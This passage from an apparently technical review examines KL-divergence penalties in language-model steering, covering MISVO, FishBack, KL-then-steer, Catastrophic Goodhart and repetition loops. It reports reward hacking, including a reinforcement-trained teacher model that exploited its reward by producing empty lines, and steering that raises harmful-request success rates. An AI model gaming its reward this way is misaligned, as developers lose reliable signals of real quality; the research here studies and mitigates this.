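MISVO was tested on preference and coding tasks rather than toxicity. For the preference task, a small reward model scored responses to 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences collection. For coding, the score was the percentage of tests that a program passed on 120 problems. Best-of-N sampling draws the same number of responses from the unedited model and keeps the best. AISP also edits the final hidden states, but tries random changes and combines them according to their scores. The table shows AISP's coding result for the better of two settings.

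| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preference | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preference | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preference | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Coding | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Coding | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Coding | Llama 3 8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

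MISVO has the highest mean in six of the seven settings, tying with best-of-N in one of them. Its coherence scores were close to those of best-of-N. On Gemma 3 4B in the preference task, for example, both scored 0.632. The coherence score is the similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the response, so it measures whether a response is on topic but would not detect many grammatical errors. The preference task used the same reward model to guide the search and score the result, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's quirks.

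Another test compared penalties on LFM2.5 1.2B, using 100 prompts. The KL divergence in the table is summed over all positions and measured on texts that the base model wrote.

| Method | Best reward | Length of the edit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO, Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
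| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty reduced the divergence by 70% compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. The length penalty almost prevented steering, as one would expect if it also penalises harmless directions. The published comparison has only one result for each penalty, though, and a weaker length penalty might have done better. An edit with a divergence of only 0.9 nats should leave the best of 256 samples about as good as before. But the edit's reward is 0.5 below that of best-of-N, so differences in sampling or chance probably affect these scores too.

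"Minimally invasive" also seems too mild a description of a 47.5-nat divergence. Mudgal and colleagues use a bound of ln K − (K − 1)/K for the divergence caused by choosing the best of K samples, which is 4.5 nats for 256 samples. The steered model therefore moved much further from its starting point than choosing the best of 256 samples would have moved it.

It also moved further than the exact objective would allow. At λ = 1, the best edit's divergence in nats can't exceed the amount it adds to the average reward. Even if every response had scored 9.60, a divergence of 47.5 nats would require the base model's average reward to be about −38, which is implausible when its best responses average 8.89. The divergence in the table was measured on the base model's texts rather than the steered model's, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

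One possible cause is the approximation, which can greatly underestimate the divergence that larger edits produce. It can't be the only cause, because the direct KL penalty led to an even larger divergence. Updates based on 16 responses are noisy, and the noise may have pushed the vectors away from zero faster than either penalty pulled them back. The Fisher penalty has an advantage here because its gradient comes from a fixed matrix instead of being estimated from each new batch.

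The method is also slower and uses more memory than best-of-N. On LFM2.5 1.2B, it took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 GB, while best-of-N took 24 seconds and used 3.7 GB.

### Applying the same cost to inner layers

Most steering vectors enter at an inner layer, where later layers transform the edit before it reaches the logits. For a small edit, a matrix J, called the Jacobian, describes how a change at the inner layer alters the final hidden state. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use it to convert the Fisher matrix F into a cost matrix for the inner layer:

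G = Jᵀ F J

They then look for the edit that changes a concept score by a chosen amount with the smallest KL divergence. Let the vector s contain the rates at which the score rises with each number in the hidden state. This edit points in the direction G⁻¹s. The usual additive methods work as if edits of equal size caused the same KL divergence in every direction.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and increasing either by the same amount raises the score equally, but changing the first adds four times as much to the KL penalty. Adding 0.5 to each gives a penalty of ½ × (4 × 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.625. Adding 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second raises the score by the same amount, but the penalty is 0.4 because most of the change is to the second number.

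Wang and colleagues tested this on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". They adjusted each method's strength until the intended form was equally likely with every method, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words had changed relative to one another. On GPT-2 small, the median divergence was 1.4 times as high with CAA as with FishBack, and 6.5 times as high with the worst of the other methods. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, divergence at early and middle layers was 1.8 to 3.6 times as high with the other methods as with FishBack.

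FishBack caused less divergence than CAA in only about 70% of cases on each model. On the larger models, it also needs a few hundred partial runs of the model per case. The test covers only a single next-word prediction and a simple grammatical change, so it doesn't show whether the method would keep longer text coherent while removing toxicity.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

A KL penalty can also change the model instead of the edit. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduces KL-then-steer, which first trains a model so that steering vectors disturb its ordinary answers less, then steers it. KL-then-steer loses one advantage of steering because it requires training, but the user can still choose a vector and its strength afterwards.

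In each training step, the program picks a random concept such as anger or crime and computes a steering vector from sentences about that concept and about harmless ones such as tennis. It multiplies the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and adds it to the hidden states while the model processes an ordinary request. The training then reduces

KL( steered model being trained ‖ original model without steering )

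In one batch out of eight, the program adds no vector, so that the model also learns to behave normally without one. Stickland and colleagues used this method to train a small set of extra weights for Llama 2 7B Chat on 200,000 requests. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

The training covers almost only ordinary requests, so the vectors can still affect other prompts. If it covered every kind of prompt and succeeded completely, steering would stop working. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale from 1 to 10. One vector makes the model more cautious about harmful requests, and the other makes it less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with an answer the user suggests.

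| Steering vector | Strength | Original model | After KL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| Harmlessness | 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |
| Against sycophancy | 1 | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| Against sycophancy | 1.5 | 6.13 | 6.24 |

At a strength of 0.5, the harmlessness vector lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points, while the trained model with the same steering scored only 0.10 below the unsteered original. At 0.75, the training recovered only about a quarter of the loss. For the vector against sycophancy, the trained model's lead over the original is about the same with and without steering, so the MT-Bench scores don't show that the training made that vector less harmful. With 80 questions, differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

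The vector against sycophancy kept its effect after training, even though the training hadn't targeted sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, steering at strength 1 reduced the share of answers that followed the user's suggestion from 71% to 41% in the original model and from 68% to 35% in the trained one. The share of correct answers rose from 28% to 37% in the original model and from 28% to 41% in the trained one.

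For the harmlessness vector, a simpler method worked about as well as KL training. Stickland and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states to recognise suspicious prompts, and steered only when it flagged one. It classified 80% of the MT-Bench questions as harmless, so the model answered those without steering. At strength 0.5, using the classifier raised the original model's score from 6.05 to 6.43, the same score as with KL training. Combining the two gave 6.59.

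## What a KL penalty does not prevent

A small KL divergence does limit how often the edited model can write incoherent text. Let e be the probability that the base model writes an incoherent text and Q the probability that the edited model does. Sort all possible texts into two groups, incoherent and coherent. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence, so

KL(q ‖ p) ≥ Q ln(Q/e) + (1 − Q) ln( (1 − Q)/(1 − e) )

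The terms that contain only Q add up to at least −ln 2, a value they reach when Q is one half. The term with 1 − e in it is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is KL ≥ Q ln(1/e) − ln 2, or

Q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/e)

Suppose the base model writes incoherent text one time in a million and the edit adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token. Over 100 tokens the divergence is 5 nats, and the bound on the edited model's probability of writing incoherent text is (5 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 0.41. This bound is nearly tight, because an edit that made all incoherent texts more likely by the same factor, until they accounted for 41% of the output, would produce a divergence of almost exactly 5 nats.

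The bound weakens as the text grows longer. At the same KL divergence per token, it is 0.77 for 200 tokens and exceeds 1 for 300 tokens, so it no longer rules anything out. The base model's own chance of a lapse also grows with length, which weakens the bound further.

### When the reward outweighs the penalty

The bound requires a known divergence, but a penalty doesn't cap divergence, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the exact solution from the previous section, each text's base probability is multiplied by exp(reward/λ). A text with a base probability of one in a million therefore makes up about half of the output once its reward exceeds that of all other texts by 13.8 × λ. That margin is 6.9 at λ = 0.5, but only 0.14 at PPLM's coefficient of 0.01. Because PPLM's reward is the logarithm of a probability, the classifier would only have to give the text a probability of having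 the attribute 1.15 times as high as for other texts. PPLM's few small updates don't reach the exact solution, which probably helps it avoid such unlikely texts.

Bounded rewards make the penalty much safer. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.5, no text can become more than 7.4 times as likely as before, so the probability of incoherent text stays below eight in a million.

A KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as a text's true quality plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if very high values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. It proves that if the rewards of the base model's texts are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target reward and any positive limit on divergence, some edited model has an average reward above the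 target and a divergence below the limit.

The proof uses a modified version of the base model in which texts with a reward above some threshold t are more likely, with a combined probability of c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the base model for c = 10, both when the reward has a heavy tail (the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t³) and when it has a light tail (probability exp(−t)).

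| Threshold t | Texts above t after the edit | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, a steered model can achieve the same gain in reward with a smaller KL divergence from the base model by favouring rarer texts with more extreme rewards. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and true quality is light-tailed, average quality stays close to the base model's because the two models are almost identical, so nearly all the gain in reward is error.

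This result holds whether or not the errors are related to quality. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they concede that independence seems not to hold in practice.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that an optimiser will find one. Rewards for texts of limited length also have a maximum, so they can only approximate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of these models, Starling 7B, would score extremely highly. A language model that wrote the best of these texts 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.02 higher.

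Many steering rewards can't meet the theorem's condition because they have an upper bound. The logarithm of an attribute probability never exceeds 0, and a toxicity score never exceeds 1. The raw output of a classifier or reward model, like the one MISVO used for preferences, has no upper bound. A bound rules out the catastrophic case but doesn't prevent ordinary errors, such as a classifier rating "great great great" as highly positive.

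### Hard limits on the divergence

Tuning λ may not solve this, because a suitable value may not exist. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the model never learned anything. They switched to a hard limit on the divergence of the whole text.

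Steering methods can apply a hard KL limit to each token. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language-model agents, tries several strengths at every step and uses the largest that keeps KL(p ‖ q) under a threshold. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead analyses how far an added vector can shift the output distribution and scales the vector to satisfy a KL constraint.

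Applying the same KL limit at every token allows the strongest edits where attribute words fit least. Suppose a program can add a bias of 1, 2 or 4 to positive words, and the limit is 0.25 nats per token. After "The painting", where "good" has a base probability of 0.06, a bias of 4 would produce a divergence of 1.20 nats, so the program uses 2. Where positive words don't fit and have a base probability of 0.001, a bias of 4 produces a divergence of only 0.05 nats, so the program uses 4. A misplaced word then appears there 5% of the time. Over 20 such positions, the chance of at least one misplaced word is about 65%, compared with 14% for a constant bias of 2. A limit on the whole text avoids this if the program concentrates its edits where the words fit.

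Kwa and colleagues doubt that even a cap on the total divergence would help against heavy-tailed errors. To exploit more extreme errors without raising the divergence, a model must either make them less often or give up some quality elsewhere. Once the average reward is large, giving up quality loses less reward than making the errors less often, so they expect quality to end up no better than the base model's. They argue this informally rather than proving it.

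### Repetition gets cheaper as it goes on

At each step, the KL divergence measures how much the edited and base models' next-token probabilities differ, given the text the edited model has written so far. Once that text repeats itself, the base model may also assign a high probability to more repetition, so continuing the loop adds very little to the KL penalty.

A limit on average KL divergence can allow an edited model to repeat one word over and over. Suppose the base model gives this word a probability of 0.01 the first time, 0.3 the second time and 0.99 from then on. The first two words add 4.6 and 1.2 nats, and the next 98 add 0.01 each. The total is 6.8 nats, or 0.07 per token, which is within an average limit of 0.1 nats per token. A bias of 3 towards well-placed attribute words at eight positions would add slightly more than all 100 repeated words. If the repetition runs to 1,000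 tokens, the average falls to 0.016.

The assumption behind this example is realistic. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) placed the same sentence in the context ten times, and the sentence became much more probable in every language model tested. Even one repeated token started the effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found the effect strongest for sentences that were initially probable. A fluent phrase should therefore loop more easily than a jumble of words, which fits the grammatical carrot sentences that Macocco and colleagues got from steering.

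Newer evidence comes from speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes inserting the word "purple" into a conversation where it hadn't occurred. The more often it was inserted, the more often the two models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

Cohen and colleagues come closest to measuring how much KL divergence repetition adds. Their trained model wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model that was also the base model, wrote the student's. More positive student replies received a higher reward, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. When KL divergence was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the trained model used much of that limit early on to switch to empty lines. The student's replies became empty too, and continuing with empty lines then added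 almost no KL divergence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's teacher to the one trained with a 20-nat KL limit in 89% of comparisons. Tightening the limit to 10 nats helped only a little, as the base model still won 85%. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the limit, the average divergence per token fell, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and grew at 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

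Cohen and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between the base model and the people whose writing it learned from. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor can't rule out simple patterns, so it gives them a higher probability than they would have in human writing. A limit of 10 nats lets the model always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this, so the model had probably moved further from human writing than from the base model. They propose measuring divergence from a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of human behaviour would give it. Nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a language model in practice.

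They trained their model instead of steering it, and it stopped producing text rather than repeating a phrase. None of the studies discussed here measures KL divergence as a steered text begins to loop, so the claim that loops add little divergence under steering is an inference.

An exact KL penalty might even encourage loops. Entesari and colleagues split its gradient at each position into two parts, the effect on the current token's divergence and the effect on the divergence of all later tokens. The second part favours words after which the two models will make similar predictions, as they do in a loop. MISVO leaves this part out, which might make it less prone to loops, but this is also an inference.

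Repetition also occurs without steering. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck repeating itself while working in a code editor, and proposes penalising repetition directly.

### Toxicity that the base model already has

If the base model writes toxic text, a KL penalty discourages changes that would make the text less toxic as well as changes that would make it incoherent. Suppose half of the base model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, and the reward is 1 for a harmless text and 0 for a toxic one. The exact solution reduces the toxic share to 27% at λ = 1 and 12% at λ = 0.5, but the share stays above zero for any positive λ.

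In principle, a KL penalty conflicts only mildly with removing toxicity. An ideal edit would remove the toxic continuations and keep the others in their original proportions. If half the original probability is on toxic continuations, this edit has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the whole text. An edit with ten times that divergence must be changing a lot besides toxicity, and the penalty should discourage those changes. Removing the last of the toxicity adds the most divergence. Lowering the toxic share from 50% to 40% adds 0.02 nats, while lowering it from 10% to zero adds 0.33.

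Rare toxic outputs are hard to remove even without a KL penalty. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of GPT-2 to continue "This man is a" less toxically. They limited continuations to two tokens so that they could calculate the total probability of swearwords exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model now seldom wrote swearwords and training can directly discourage only what the model writes.

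Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to find bad outputs, then made those outputs less likely in the main model. The main model produced far fewer swearwords, without lowering the average reward. In larger experiments that did include a KL penalty, the method also gave a better trade-off between the rate of bad outputs and the penalised reward.

Steering methods that learn from their own samples probably have the same problem. With 16 samples per round, as in some of the MISVO experiments, a toxic continuation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in fewer than 2% of rounds.

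### Which prompts and which words

Every reported divergence is an average over a set of prompts. Like average perplexity, it can be low even when the change is much larger on the few texts that mention minorities.

Two edits with the same divergence can also have very different effects. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) scaled a vector meant to reduce sycophancy and 320 random vectors so that each caused a divergence of about 0.1 nats on neutral prompts. In Qwen3 14B, the sycophancy vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.2 logits on average, while 95% of the random vectors shifted it by less than 2.4 logits. Reversing the sycophancy vector, which should cause about the same divergence when the edit is small, shifted the preference by 3.9 logits the other way. A low divergence on neutral prompts therefore doesn't show how much the answers change on other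 prompts, or in which direction. Luo and colleagues note that the divergence also depends on the model and on how many tokens the measurement covers.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, turn this dependence into a tool. Steering a model towards a trait such as self-awareness can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Their method, CAST, finds a single direction in the steering vector that causes this and removes it. It measures divergence differently on three kinds of prompt:

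- On harmful requests, it compares the steered model with the base model only on words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", and tries to keep those words probable.
- On prompts about the trait, it limits the full KL divergence from the original steered model, which preserves the intended effect.
- On harmless requests, it allows no increase in the probability of refusal words.

The measure sums p × ln(p/q) over refusal words only, where p is a word's probability in the base model and q is its probability in the steered model. If "cannot" has a probability of 60% in the base model and 20% in the steered model, it contributes 0.66 to the sum. If steering raises the probability to 90%, it contributes −0.24, so the method can make refusals more frequent than in the base model. The probabilities of all other words can change freely, whereas a full KL penalty would also resist the steering effect.

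The last two requirements are limits rather than penalties with a fixed weight. The user sets only the tolerances, and the program keeps raising the weight on a limit while the edit exceeds it, then lowers the weight once the edit complies.

Li and Kasneci tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary steering raised the average success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers by 10 to 18 percentage points. With CAST, the rate was below the unsteered level on two models and less than one point above it on the third. On average, the models kept 88% to 113% of the intended change in behaviour, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about three points.

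When Li and Kasneci removed both limits in one test, the model refused almost everything, so refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the steering effect reversed.

These results concern refusals, but the approach might also ease the conflict between limiting KL divergence and reducing toxicity. A program could measure divergence only on function words, or only on prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, so that changes elsewhere aren't penalized. None of the studies discussed here has tried this.

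### Ranking samples and checking the text

Choosing the best of several unedited samples protects coherence far better than its KL divergence suggests. If each text from the base model has probability e of being incoherent, the best of K texts is incoherent with probability at most K × e. With 256 samples and e at one in a million, that limit is 0.03%. Choosing the best of 256 has a KL divergence of up to 4.5 nats, and the KL bound alone would allow a 38% chance of incoherence. The K × e limit is tighter because choosing among K samples can make any single text at most K times as likely, whereas KL divergence limits only an average over texts.

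The drawback is that the base model has to produce the attribute without steering, which GPT-2 seldom did in the PPLM topic experiments. Ranking samples from the edited model avoids this problem but loses the guarantee, because e is then the edited model's rate of incoherent text.

A program can also check the quality of the text directly and treat KL as only one of several warning signs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest strength at which the model does not clearly degenerate, for example by concentrating its probability on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. The program then searches below that strength for the setting that expresses the concept most while keeping a measure of quality, such as cross-entropy, within a set limit. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity and can miss repetition in the same way, so it needs a second check,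 such as the type-token ratio or a language model acting as judge. A strength that passes on the test prompts may still fail on others, so if time and compute allow, the program should also check each finished text and regenerate those that fail.
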